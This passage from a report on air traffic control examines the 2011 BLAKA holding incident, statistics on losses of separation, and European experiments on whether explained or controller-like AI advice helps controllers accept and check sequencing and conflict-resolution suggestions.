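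The comparison is limited because the Hold Window followed a fixed rule that would fit in one line of text, whereas nobody can explain in one line how a neural network chooses a landing order. Also, every piece of information that would have stopped the chain of events at BLAKA was a plain fact, such as a speed, a position, an occupied level or a sort rule. The case therefore supports showing controllers what has changed and how a list works. It doesn't show whether explaining an AI tool's reasoning would help them, because no tool's reasoning produced the order.

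### Alerts and other last barriers

Many control centres have a short-term conflict alert, which projects aircraft tracks forward and warns the controller if any pair will come too close within a set period. No such alert was available to the controller at BLAKA. Holding patterns are difficult for the software because the aircraft turn constantly and are stacked only 1,000 feet apart. A straight-line projection from the middle of a turn predicts the wrong path, and a small error in the projected climb or descent can make a properly separated pair look like a conflict. Providers often suppress the alert around holds because controllers would soon learn to ignore frequent false alarms, even though a wrong descent clearance is especially dangerous there.

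Even a working alert can come late. In April 2012, a 737 and an Airbus A330 converged at the same level near Tindal in northern Australia, about 16 minutes after one controller had handed over to another. According to the ATSB review, the aircraft were only 5.2 miles apart when the alert sounded, just above the five-mile minimum, and came within about 3.5 miles of each other before the controller could establish vertical separation.

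After the Qantas crew, the next barrier at BLAKA would have been the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), onboard equipment that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and can issue instructions to climb or descend. Australian rules required it on airliners of this size. It worked near Williamtown in February 2011, after a controller turned a 737 towards a business jet. The two aircraft passed within 0.7 miles and 400 feet, and the 737's crew restored vertical separation by following the TCAS instruction to descend.

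TCAS is designed to prevent collisions, not to enforce separation minima, so it may give no warning when two aircraft are near each other but not converging quickly. The ATSB's *Separation occurrence involving Boeing 737, VH-VZM, and Boeing 737, VH-VZW* (2024) describes such a case at Sydney in April 2023. A small jet took 73 seconds to clear the runway after landing, about 23 seconds longer than the tower controller had expected. By the time one 737 had started its take-off, another was too close behind on its approach. The controller was about to tell the second crew to break off the approach when the shift manager inadvertently said "wait", which delayed the instruction by about 12 seconds. At their closest, the two aircraft were 0.8 miles and 330 feet apart as they climbed away. Neither crew could see the other aircraft, and neither TCAS gave an alert.

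| Incident | Closest distance and height difference | What prompted or restored separation |
|---|---|---|
| Williamtown, February 2011 | 0.7 NM, 400 ft | TCAS instruction to the crew |
| BLAKA, July 2011 | 3.9 NM, 400 ft | Query from the other crew |
| Near Tindal, April 2012 | About 3.5 NM, same level | Conflict alert to the controller |
| Sydney, April 2023 | 0.8 NM, 330 ft | Tower controllers watching both aircraft |

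The distances are not directly comparable because the Sydney controllers were separating the aircraft by eye. They kept both in sight, and the ATSB concluded that they had enough information to separate them this way. A different barrier resolved each case, and in two of the four it was on board an aircraft. A sequencing tool that reduced controllers' attention to the radar display would increase dependence on these barriers without making any of them more reliable.

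According to the ATSB review, the controller, who is trained to resolve unusual situations, is arguably the most important defence after a loss of separation. But in six of the 12 incidents that the ATSB investigated in depth in 2011 and 2012, the controller did not at first detect the problem, and an alert to the controller or the crew prompted the response.

The worldwide commercial jet fleet had two fatal mid-air collisions between 2002 and 2011, and the TCAS barrier failed in both. In the 2006 collision over Brazil, one aircraft's transponder was inadvertently off. In the 2002 collision near Überlingen, Germany, one crew kept following a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb.

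### Why the ATSB blamed training

The ATSB's summary of its findings on BLAKA concentrates on the controller's preparation for the Gold Coast sector, which included the hold, and does not mention the Hold Window. Airservices Australia, the country's civil air traffic control provider, had cut the planned on-the-job training from six weeks to four, assigned the controller several training officers instead of one, and required the controller to staff another position at times during and immediately after the training. The ATSB concluded that the controller had probably not consolidated effective control techniques for the sector, particularly for a high workload.

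The Bureau considered the lost fortnight less important than the lack of any requirement at Airservices to carry out and document a systematic risk assessment before shortening a controller's training. In response, Airservices promised a form for these assessments, which the controller's line manager and the operational training manager would both have to help complete, and other improvements to training.

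This explains the first wrong clearance well. A controller who habitually checked the levels below an aircraft before every descent would have found the Qantas aircraft, whatever the Hold Window showed. It explains the misread list less well. Other controllers had the same misunderstanding, so in two more weeks experienced colleagues might have passed it on instead of correcting it. Training can teach a controller to check a display against other evidence, but it corrects a false belief about the display only if the instructor understands the display correctly.

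The controller had also not been trained to recover from compromised separation, when aircraft are, or soon will be, unsafely close. A later incident suggests that this training helps. In 2018, two 737s flew towards each other between airspace controlled from Brisbane and the military airspace around Amberley. The Brisbane unit had rearranged its control positions without telling Amberley, so Amberley lost time finding the right controller to call. According to Australian Aviation, the aircraft came within 2.1 miles and 650 feet of each other, where the rules required 3 miles or 1,000 feet. The ATSB's *Loss of separation highlights importance of clear communication and coordination* credits conflict resolution training with the successful recovery. By 2023, controllers in the Sydney tower had to repeat recovery training every three years, with four simulator sessions.

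BLAKA resembled several other cases of its time. The ATSB review examined all 12 of the Bureau's in-depth investigations into incidents from 2011 and 2012. Nine were losses of separation, and in the other three controllers could no longer guarantee separation. Seven of the 12 involved problems between controllers and computers, such as a controller not knowing how a function worked or a conflict alert being unavailable or inactive. In five of those seven, the controller also had little experience of the sector. The review warns that an issue found in an investigation did not necessarily contribute to the incident, so these counts measure only how often the problems were present.

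### Earlier cases of a changed order

A very similar incident happened 19 years earlier at Maroochydore, north of Brisbane. The ATSB's *Loss of separation involving a Fokker B.V. F28 MK 3000, VH-EWG* describes how the Fokker and a 737 had to hold there on 9 August 1992. The Fokker was to land first, but its pilot had slowed down on the way, and the 737 had already entered the hold at a lower level. When an aircraft ahead of them left the hold, the controller descended the Fokker through the 737's level without the required distance between them.

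The 1992 case matches BLAKA in the plan, the slower leading aircraft, the lower following aircraft and the wrong descent. But in 1992 Australia had not yet introduced the computer system its controllers used in 2011. Controllers can evidently make this mistake without the Hold Window, which is a good reason to treat the display at BLAKA as reinforcing the error rather than causing it. The 1992 case also suggests that the weak point is the moment when a controller acts on a remembered sequence, with or without software.

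In April 2011, three months before BLAKA, a sequencing delay caused a problem before the delayed aircraft reached the hold. A 737 and an Airbus A320 were at the same level on a one-way route near Armidale in New South Wales, with the 737 in front. The 737 would have to hold for its place in the Sydney sequence, so the controller let it slow down early. According to the ATSB, the controller did not identify how this would affect its spacing from the A320 behind. The ATSB classed this as a loss of separation assurance, meaning the controller could no longer guarantee the minimum distance. A list of Sydney arrivals would have been little help, because the A320 was going to Williamtown and had no place in that sequence.

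A case from 1991 is a looser parallel. Three aircraft were approaching Eildon Weir on their way to Melbourne, and two of them had to hold. The controller planned to let the higher of the two leave first, so decided to descend it below the other, according to the ATSB's *Loss of separation involving Airbus A320, VH-HYB and Boeing 727, VH-TBN*. The loss of separation was between the lower aircraft and the third, a Boeing 727 passing to one side of the hold. Here the controller had the right order in mind, and the problem arose in rearranging the aircraft to match it.

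None of these cases began with software reordering a list. American procedures come closer, because controllers must follow a tool's times. Time Based Flow Management, the successor to NASA's Traffic Management Advisor, assigns each flight a time to cross a point on its route, a practice known as metering. The FAA's *Section 1. General*, part of its rules for controllers, requires them to meet these times to within one minute. If there are "significant jumps" in the countdown that shows how much delay a flight still has to absorb, controllers may instead space the affected aircraft by a set number of miles or minutes until the times settle.

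The exception shows that the FAA expects the tool's times to be unstable occasionally. The main rule also complicates any study of automation bias, since an American controller who follows a doubtful metering time may be obeying the rule rather than over-trusting the software. The rule doesn't change the duty to keep aircraft apart. *Guaranteed Conflict* (Ge, Sun and Fleming, 2019) cites several reports of general confusion about how to use and implement these time-based functions.

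If sudden changes in metering times have contributed to losses of separation, controllers may well have reported it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential, voluntary reports from people who work in aviation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASRS received 219,092 reports between 2008 and 2011, and analysts used their own judgement to select a subset for the public database. ASRS's *Controller Reports* (2008) is a sample of 50 recent reports that analysts had screened for relevance. Such collections can reveal unexpected types of problems, but they cannot show how common those problems are.

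None of these official sources describes a confirmed incident involving an AI sequencing tool, but this is only weak evidence that such tools are safe. Learning-based sequencing assistants are still in trials, so they have had little opportunity to contribute to an incident. An incident report would also mention a tool's role only if someone had asked which order was on the screen, when it had last changed and what the controller believed it meant. At BLAKA, investigators learned about the sorting problem because they examined the controller's understanding of the display as well as the radar data and the clearances.

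### How often separation is lost

Australian controllers and pilots reported 531 losses of separation to the ATSB in the four and a half years to June 2012, or about one every three days. There was little or no risk of a collision in 86 percent of them. The ATSB rated the risk as elevated in 28 cases, about six a year, which means that someone took evasive action or should have. No two aircraft being separated by Australian air traffic control had ever collided in flight.

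Controllers' actions contributed to 55 percent of the losses, pilots' actions to 50 percent, and both to 9 percent. The controllers' errors were most often in planning or monitoring, and BLAKA involved both. In en route airspace, controllers' actions contributed to 1.13 losses per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a controller who handles an average of ten aircraft at a time for five hours a shift, 200 shifts a year, would contribute to about one loss every nine years.

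The Bureau did not count changes in sequence as a separate cause, so the share of losses that began like BLAKA is unknown. The figures for display problems are little more helpful because they depend heavily on how closely each case was investigated, and most of the 531 cases had no formal investigation. The table compares the 292 losses involving a controller's actions with the 12 in-depth investigations.

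| Factor | Share of 292 losses involving controllers | Share of 12 in-depth investigations |
|---|---|---|
| High workload | 41 (14%) | 7 (58%) |
| Problems with training | 11 (4%) | 5 (42%) |
| Problems with displays, controls or computers | 7 (2%) | 7 (58%) |

The categories do not match exactly. The computer problems in the right-hand column include missing conflict alerts, while most of the display problems in the middle column concerned difficulty seeing aircraft on radar. The Bureau also chose which incidents to investigate in depth, so those 12 are not a random sample. Even so, the difference between 2 and 58 percent suggests that brief incident reports miss many software problems. An airline or regulator that relied on such reports to judge an AI sequencing tool could easily conclude that the tool caused no trouble.

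Losses of separation are also hard to study in trials because they are rare. At the Australian en route rate, a trial covering 100,000 flight hours would have a 32 percent chance of finishing without a single loss involving a controller's actions. If a new tool doubled the rate, the trial would still have about a 10 percent chance of finishing without one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had not risen, the organisers would need about 265,000 flight hours without any such loss, and a tool as safe as the old arrangements would pass that test only one time in 20.

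## Whether explanations or familiar solutions help

Because losses of separation are so rare, researchers comparing tools have usually measured whether controllers accept the software's advice, a choice controllers make every few minutes. Researchers have tried to make the advice easier to work with by explaining it (transparency) or by making it resemble what the controller would have done without help (conformance).

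MAHALO, a European project on both explanations and familiar solutions, defines conformance in its *High-level questions* as an apparent match between human and machine solutions. Only the visible result has to match, so a neural network's advice conforms if it and the controller would both turn the same aircraft ten degrees right, even for entirely different reasons. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, gives a nickname to each combination of transparency and conformance.

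| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI": it does something strange, and the controller doesn't know why | "Peculiar AI": it does something strange, but the controller knows why |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI": it does the right thing, but the controller doesn't know why | "Perfect AI": it does the right thing, and the controller knows why |

In the four-aircraft example, a controller who expected M1 to land second would find H2's jump "stupid" if the list showed only the new order, and "peculiar" if it also showed M2's late arrival. One problem with these labels is that they equate familiar advice with correct advice. At BLAKA, a tool would have counted as "perfect" if it had recommended the same descent through an occupied level and given the controller's own reason for it.

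### Controllers judging their own solutions

The earliest of these experiments tested whether controllers would accept their own solutions if they thought a computer had produced them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, which was part of a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. The researchers then rotated each scenario and renamed its entry and exit points so the same conflict looked new.

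About two weeks later, the controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and afterwards they said they had not recognised the replays.

They accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own solutions, taking 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Both differences were statistically significant.

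Controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. If they would have rejected a quarter of any workable advice, then more than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions were not due to unfamiliarity. Prejudice against computers is one possible reason, but a small follow-up found little sign of it. Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but accepted the human's advice no more often than the machine's.

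Controllers' inconsistency is a better explanation. Westin found that controllers facing the same conflict several times usually kept to the same broad strategy, such as passing one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. A replayed solution could therefore be one the controller no longer favoured.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as familiarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. If so, acceptance can rise because controllers are checking less, which is undesirable for safety.

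MUFASA couldn't test whether familiarity makes people accept bad advice, because every replayed solution was safe. Westin warns that controllers could accept and trust a system that solves problems as they do, regardless of how well it performs.

### Personal, group and optimal advice

MAHALO varied conformance and transparency together. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Excluding two with faulty data left 18 Italian controllers with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 Swedish controllers with an average of 16.5.

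In the first session, each controller resolved six conflict scenarios by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine work, detected conflicts and suggested a new heading for one of the two aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two of those scenarios, three kinds of advice and three displays.

Personal advice imitated the individual controller. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, with 720 solutions from Italy used for the Italian sessions and 1,296 from both countries for the Swedish ones. Optimal advice came from a reinforcement-learning program that ignored controllers' habits and whose goal was to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

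The plainest display showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle one added a diagram that marked in red the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest display also described the solution in text and gave the model's target distance between the two aircraft as they passed.

The researchers recorded how far controllers altered the advice, how quickly they responded, and how much they changed the planned passing distance. The controllers rated their workload, how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution, and how well they understood the reason for it. Only the Swedish sessions had a reject button. Italian controllers could instead change the heading or choose a new level, but only for the aircraft the system had picked.

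The kind of advice mattered, but not in a consistent way.

| Site and conflict | Passing distance sought by the optimal advice | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68-degree crossing | 6.6 NM | Optimal higher than personal and group |
| Italy, 134-degree crossing | 7.7 NM | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68-degree crossing | 10.7 NM | Personal and optimal higher than group |
| Sweden, 134-degree crossing | 10.5 NM | Personal and group higher than optimal |

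Controllers' use of the advice varied as much as their ratings of it. At the 68-degree crossing, Italian controllers changed the passing distance by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimal, 1.52 when it was group advice and 1.62 when it was personal. Swedish controllers showed the reverse order, with average changes of 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group and 2.02 for optimal. They had rated optimal advice well on that conflict, so people can agree with a suggestion and still change it a good deal.

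Much of the inconsistency probably comes from the models. The "optimal" program had different options at the two sites. In Italy, its advice appeared about 20 seconds into the run and was designed to produce a fairly tight pass. In Sweden, the advice appeared after more than a minute and a half and was designed to keep the aircraft about twice the required five miles apart.

The personal advice was also not closely tailored to each controller. There was too little data to train a reliable network for each one, so the researchers worked out each person's pattern from six attempts at the same conflict. Most controllers varied their solutions across those attempts. At the Italian 68-degree crossing, controllers rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was, so that result can hardly count against conformance.

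Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, though the trend was slightly negative. In the other Italian conflict, agreement with the group advice rose as the display showed more detail, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell.

Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual passing distance was to the target distance in the optimal advice. With the fullest display, at the Italian 134-degree crossing, the closer group typically left the distance unchanged (a median change of zero), while the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. The corresponding figures in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. More detail seems to have helped controllers notice when the advice didn't suit them.

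This is plausible, but the statistics are weak. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and conflict allow 84 comparisons between the groups, with only seven or nine people in each group. About four of the 84 would reach significance by chance. Westin and colleagues list 11 significant differences, one of which was in the opposite direction, with the more distant group agreeing more.

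### Why acceptance is a poor measure of understanding

Westin and colleagues had expected explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice, but later concluded that this was the wrong aim. A good explanation should raise acceptance of suitable advice and lower acceptance of unsuitable advice, so its effect on overall acceptance depends on how much of the advice is suitable. For example, if an explanation shows that two aircraft will pass 10.5 miles apart, a controller who considers seven miles plenty understands the advice and has a reason to change it.

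Acceptance can be misleading. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 suitable and ten unsuitable.

| Display | Suitable advice accepted | Unsuitable advice accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 94 | 86 |
| Informative explanation | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90 | 96 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 90 |

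The informative explanation has the lowest acceptance and the most correct decisions. The persuasive one has perfect acceptance and more correct decisions than no explanation, but controllers accept every unsuitable piece of advice. This is visible only in the third column, which an experimenter can fill in only by including advice known to be unsuitable. MUFASA and MAHALO had no such condition.

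Acceptance also depends on circumstances. Bonelli and colleagues point out that a controller short of time may accept a solution they disagree with. MAHALO also collected self-rated understanding, which is little better as evidence. A person can feel that they understand advice without being able to predict how it would change if one aircraft flew 20 knots faster. Asking for that prediction would be a more demanding test.

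### Experts, students and the time to read

Two other European projects of the same period concentrated on explanations. In one of them, ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average age of 41, and ten were students about to start work at a control centre, with an average age of 22. An optimisation program calculated a solution to each conflict. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use.

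The "black box" display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give. The heat map added the alternatives the program had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

| | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding of how the system reached the solution (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
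| Students' understanding (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred this display | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred this display | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Participants felt they understood the solution best with the black box, which gave no explanation. The difference between the black box and the storyboard was significant for the whole sample, but not for the experts alone. In a separate breakdown by difficulty, the three displays scored almost the same on the question of why the system had chosen its solution, so the safest reading is that the explanations did not help. Familiarity may account for part of the preference, because the black box looked most like the tools the experts already used.

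Students trusted the advice more than experts did and rated all three displays as more acceptable. In the debriefings, experts tended to assume that their own solution was best and to judge the machine's against it, while students treated the two as equals. Students also said more often than experts that a different solution made them doubt their own. This openness helps when the machine is right but is riskier than the experts' stubbornness when it is wrong. Hurter and colleagues did not report how either group handled wrong advice, so the size of the risk is unknown.

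The experts disliked the explanations mainly because they took time. Some participants also complained that the heat map covered information on the radar display. Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations for training, debriefing and less urgent work, and leaving them out when a controller has to decide quickly.

TAPAS reached a similar conclusion by testing two tasks with different deadlines. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes trials with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic control provider. In the first trial, flow managers planned the next day's traffic with a neural network that delayed flights on the ground to relieve crowded sectors. A second program, a decision tree trained to imitate the network, displayed the factors for and against each delay.

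The managers found these explanations appropriate but too detailed for operational use. They preferred to see what a solution would do to each sector and how many flights it would affect. They were used to a EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays without explaining them, and they trusted it because it worked.

In the second trial, en route controllers received a table that described each conflict and ranked the possible clearances. The table gave facts about the traffic, such as the time to the conflict and the predicted passing distance, but no explanation of how the software had made its choice. The controllers considered this sufficient. When they disagreed with a clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict, which is further evidence that accepting a clearance does not mean agreeing with it.

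Unlike the other projects, TAPAS also tested a malfunction. The researchers made the software fail while it was resolving conflicts by itself, and in every run the controller noticed and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues don't report the number of controllers or runs, and they attribute the success to the participants' training. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skill they had used to take over.

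### What newer work adds

TRUSTY, the successor to ARTIMATION, moved from conflicts to remote towers, where controllers watch an airfield on video. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes trials in March 2025 with 17 expert controllers. Each handled traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while supervising the small airfield of Muret-Lherm, where software detected events from video and sound. The trials examined trust in the software under several operating modes and did not set out to measure controllers' performance.

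According to MDU's *TRUSTY*, the project aimed to adapt the amount of explanation to the user. CORDIS reports that the system estimates workload, stress and vigilance from brain activity and skin conductance, but that real-time adaptation is left to later research. Neither CORDIS nor ENAC gives results from the 17 controllers, so TRUSTY adds a promising idea and a realistic setting but no figures that could change the earlier findings.

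Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, builds software agents that propose clearances. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides on one clearance at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together and draws the resulting routes. For a chosen flight, the display highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, those that limited what the flight could safely do.

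The highlighting let controllers diagnose some faults. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft ahead as relevant because the one behind was closing at 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by only one mile every five minutes, so the controllers dismissed the risk. They could see that the agent was too cautious and why. In another case, they could not tell why Hawk was still steering a flight that could have gone back to its own route.

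Seeing the reasons did not make controllers trust the agents. They often judged the agents' work to be below professional standards, and one said they grew more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for the same kind of situation. This would usually count as a failure of transparency, but by Westin and colleagues' standard it is closer to a success, because the display gave controllers grounds for their distrust. The findings are preliminary and qualitative, however, and watching an agent is easier than working traffic with it.

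Falcon is the more relevant agent for sequencing because it plans for several aircraft at once. Controllers liked its complete plans but found them harder to interpret. Its set of relevant aircraft can also grow, because each aircraft that affects the chosen flight may itself be affected by others.

Other recent studies try to explain how a model works but don't test whether the explanations help controllers. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) scores how strongly each aircraft influences the others, using recorded traffic near Incheon airport in South Korea. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone and charted which inputs most affected its choices. When the aircraft was close to the zone, the zone's coordinates affected those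 choices most. But the zone never moved, so the network could not learn what a change in those coordinates would mean, and their apparent importance is hard to interpret. If this is a problem with one aircraft and one obstacle, a chart of inputs for 20 arrivals would need careful checking before anyone offered it as an explanation.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers published up to 2024. In the most useful of the newer experiments it covers, Guleria and others offered controllers three kinds of advice: the closest match to their habits, the fastest route, and a compromise between the two. Controllers liked the closest match best, followed closely by the compromise, and liked the fastest route least. By offering the compromise, a designer might therefore gain much of the efficiency of optimised advice and still give controllers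 advice they like.

Experience may determine who benefits. Guleria and others compared two controllers and found that the more experienced one accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own, while the other was willing to adopt one that seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the contrast between experts and students in ARTIMATION. Personal models also need a lot of data. The two in this study required more than 570 recorded conflicts and predicted only changes of heading.

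The survey concludes that personalisation tends to increase acceptance. This somewhat overstates the evidence. MUFASA found a clear effect, but in a follow-up, nine trainees accepted 77.8 percent of their own solutions and 66.7 percent of others', a difference that was not significant. MAHALO's results varied between conflicts. The survey also notes that designers of such aids have given little thought to the risk of over-trust.

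### From one conflict to a landing order

One controller usually handles a two-aircraft conflict, and can picture a solution before any advice appears and then compare it with the advice in seconds. A sequence change may affect four flights in three sectors, and possibly none of the controllers involved has worked out a complete order to compare with the advice.

This makes conformance harder to define. Two controllers can receive different advice on different conflicts, but a runway can have only one landing order. If the en route controller would put A first and the approach controller would put B first, the tool cannot match both preferences. Westin saw a related difficulty in any team of controllers. They train to harmonise their working styles so that each knows what to expect from the other, and software that reinforced each person's habits would work against that training.

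At best, a sequencing tool could conform to a group's usual practice. MAHALO's group advice, the nearest equivalent, did badly in one Swedish conflict and well in the other. A tool and a controller also have more opportunities to disagree about a landing order than about a single turn. If they agreed on 95 percent of neighbouring pairs, with each pair independent of the rest, they would agree on a whole list of ten aircraft only 63 percent of the time.

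An explanation of why an aircraft moved in the sequence may be out of date before the controller finishes reading it, because an arrival manager can recalculate its schedule every few seconds. ARTIMATION's participants, by contrast, had at least 30 seconds to study a solution while the traffic stood still. Freezing the order would keep explanations current for the nearest flights, but most of the reordering takes place before the freeze.

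The cause of a change may also be outside the controller's own traffic. In the four-aircraft example, H2 moved because M2 was five seconds late. If M2 was in a neighbouring sector, the controller handling H2 had no reason to watch it. Highlighting M2 as a relevant aircraft, as Bluebird's display does for conflicts, would point the controller to the cause. The controllers who have to slow M1 and M2 would need the same information. Otherwise, one controller would understand the new order while the others kept working to the old one.

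The European project HAIKU is the closest to this problem. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which proposes the order of landings and take-offs for the tower at Alicante in Spain. A learned model estimates arrival times, an optimisation routine finds the order, and fixed rules generate a short text for every change.

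When the first two aircraft swap places, the text gives the expected runway time of each and shows which is now first. In the four-aircraft example, the controller would learn from a text like this that H2 now lands before M1, but would have to open a more detailed view to learn that M2 was the cause. Controllers had tried the assistant only in early sessions with rough prototypes, and the project scheduled a realistic validation for the end of 2025.

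Explanations suit work that allows more time, so a sequence manager could probably use them better than a sector controller. If an explanation showed how little H2's move would gain, a sensible manager might well keep the old order, and acceptance would fall.

### Shared errors and fluent explanations

After the MAHALO and ARTIMATION projects, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, concluded that the greatest benefits came from high conformance with low transparency, and that an effective system need not be transparent. They recommend explanations mainly where the system and the controller disagree or the controller's understanding is poor. This makes sense for saving time, but it leaves out the case in which both are wrong in the same way. The controller then sees familiar advice, has no disagreement to resolve and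 receives no explanation.

Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs, and the controller notices an error only if they would have chosen differently. If the controller would have made two of the same errors, those two get through. Suppose a second tool, which copies the controller's habits, makes only ten errors in 1,000, but the controller would have made six of them too. Six errors then get through, three times as many as with the first tool, even though the second tool makes half as many errors overall. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has yet measured how many errors controllers share with a tool trained on their own decisions.

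The habits themselves could be poor. If controllers at an airport have always left gaps that are too small in a strong headwind, a tool that learns from their records will propose the same gaps, which will look right to them. As with the Hold Window at BLAKA, the controllers' agreement with the tool would be weak evidence that it is correct, because the tool learned its answer from them. Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that imitating individuals can reduce performance, and advise testing personalised systems against separate performance targets.

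Their advice on timing involves a similar trade-off. They suggest giving recommendations before the controller has decided what to do, which avoids wasted work and conflicts between the controller's decision and the recommendation. But the controller may then anchor on the recommendation, having no answer of their own yet.

An explanation can also weaken checking by making a wrong output sound well founded. The experts in ARTIMATION raised a related concern, that controllers who had come to trust such a tool would carry out its suggestions without checking them. The explanation may also come from a separate program that only imitates the one giving the advice, as the decision tree imitated the network in the TAPAS flow trial. If the imitation matches the network 95 percent of the time, its explanations in the other 5 percent will read just as smoothly. None of these projects compared wrong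 advice with and without an explanation, so they do not show how often a fluent explanation would mislead a controller.

The content of the explanation probably matters more than its length. If a flight plan wrongly records a heavy aircraft as a medium one and the explanation reads "medium behind medium, 77 seconds", a controller who has just heard the crew say "heavy" can spot the mistake at once. "Reordered to cut total delay by 40 seconds" is just as easy to read and may be true, but it contains nothing the controller could check against the crew's call.

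## Displays, procedures and tests for sequence changes

To check a sequence change, a controller needs something to compare it with, such as an aircraft's weight class or the name of a late flight. The message giving this information has to be short enough to read between radio calls. An ordinary arrival list shows only the new order and times, so designers could improve it a good deal without better AI.

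### The four-aircraft change as a message

In the four-aircraft example, M2's estimate slipped by five seconds and the tool moved H2 from fourth place to second. This gave three flights new times to lose. Three different controllers might be handling those flights, and each would need a slightly different message. The table rounds times to lose to the nearest half minute because controllers and crews cannot meet them to the second.

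| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Controller handling H2 | H2 now 2nd, was 4th. Lose 1 min, was 4½. M2 late. |
| Controller handling M1 | M1 now 3rd, was 2nd. Lose 3½ min, was 2. Follows H2 (heavy). |
| Controller handling M2 | M2 now 4th, was 3rd. Lose 1 min, was 0. M2 late. |
| Sequence manager | H2 up two places. M2 5 s late. Saves 4 s. Three flights affected. |

H2's controller can read the message in three seconds, at about four words a second. It shows that H2 no longer needs most of its delay, and it names M2, so the controller doesn't look for the cause in H2's own speed. M1's controller learns that the aircraft ahead is a heavy one. If the flight plan has H2's weight class wrong, the controller then has a chance to notice, provided H2's crew is on the same frequency.

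Only the sequence manager needs to know the saving. When the gain is as small as this one, the manager should get a message before anyone else does, and can then keep the old order without others having to read about a new one.

### Marking, explaining and previewing a change

Highlighting the changed rows deals with the simplest failure, in which a controller doesn't notice that the order is new. In the example, the highlight should cover M1 and M2 as well as H2, because their times to lose have changed too. But if the tool reorders flights every few minutes, half the list may be highlighted at once, and controllers will start to ignore the highlighting. A designer could limit this by marking only flights whose time to lose has changed by more than, say, 30 seconds.

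CODA, a European project on an assistant for routine en route tasks, provides some of the most detailed recent evidence on how controllers want such changes presented. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held in 2023 and 2024. The participants included eight controllers who teach at France's civil aviation university, each with more than 15 years' experience. They wanted important changes to appear on the radar display, with a symbol beside any value that the assistant had altered. CODA leaves sequencing decisions that affect separation to the controller, so these findings apply to arrival lists only by analogy. Many of the specific requests came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended.

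A short reason for a change addresses a different failure, in which the controller sees the change but misjudges what would reverse it. CODA's explanations cover what changed, which flight or task it affects, why it is happening now, what will happen if the controller does nothing, and what the controller can do. A brief cue appears automatically, and the controller can open a fuller explanation. The participants did not ask for more detail. If a controller receives 20 changes an hour, reading for three seconds per change takes one minute, while reading for 30 seconds takes ten.

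One controller commented, "You don't want to lose time by checking." This is understandable, because an assistant that needs constant checking saves no work, but it is also how automation bias begins. If a display let controllers skip checking entirely, nobody would be looking for the tool's errors. The reason a display gives for a sequence change should therefore make checking quicker without making it seem unnecessary.

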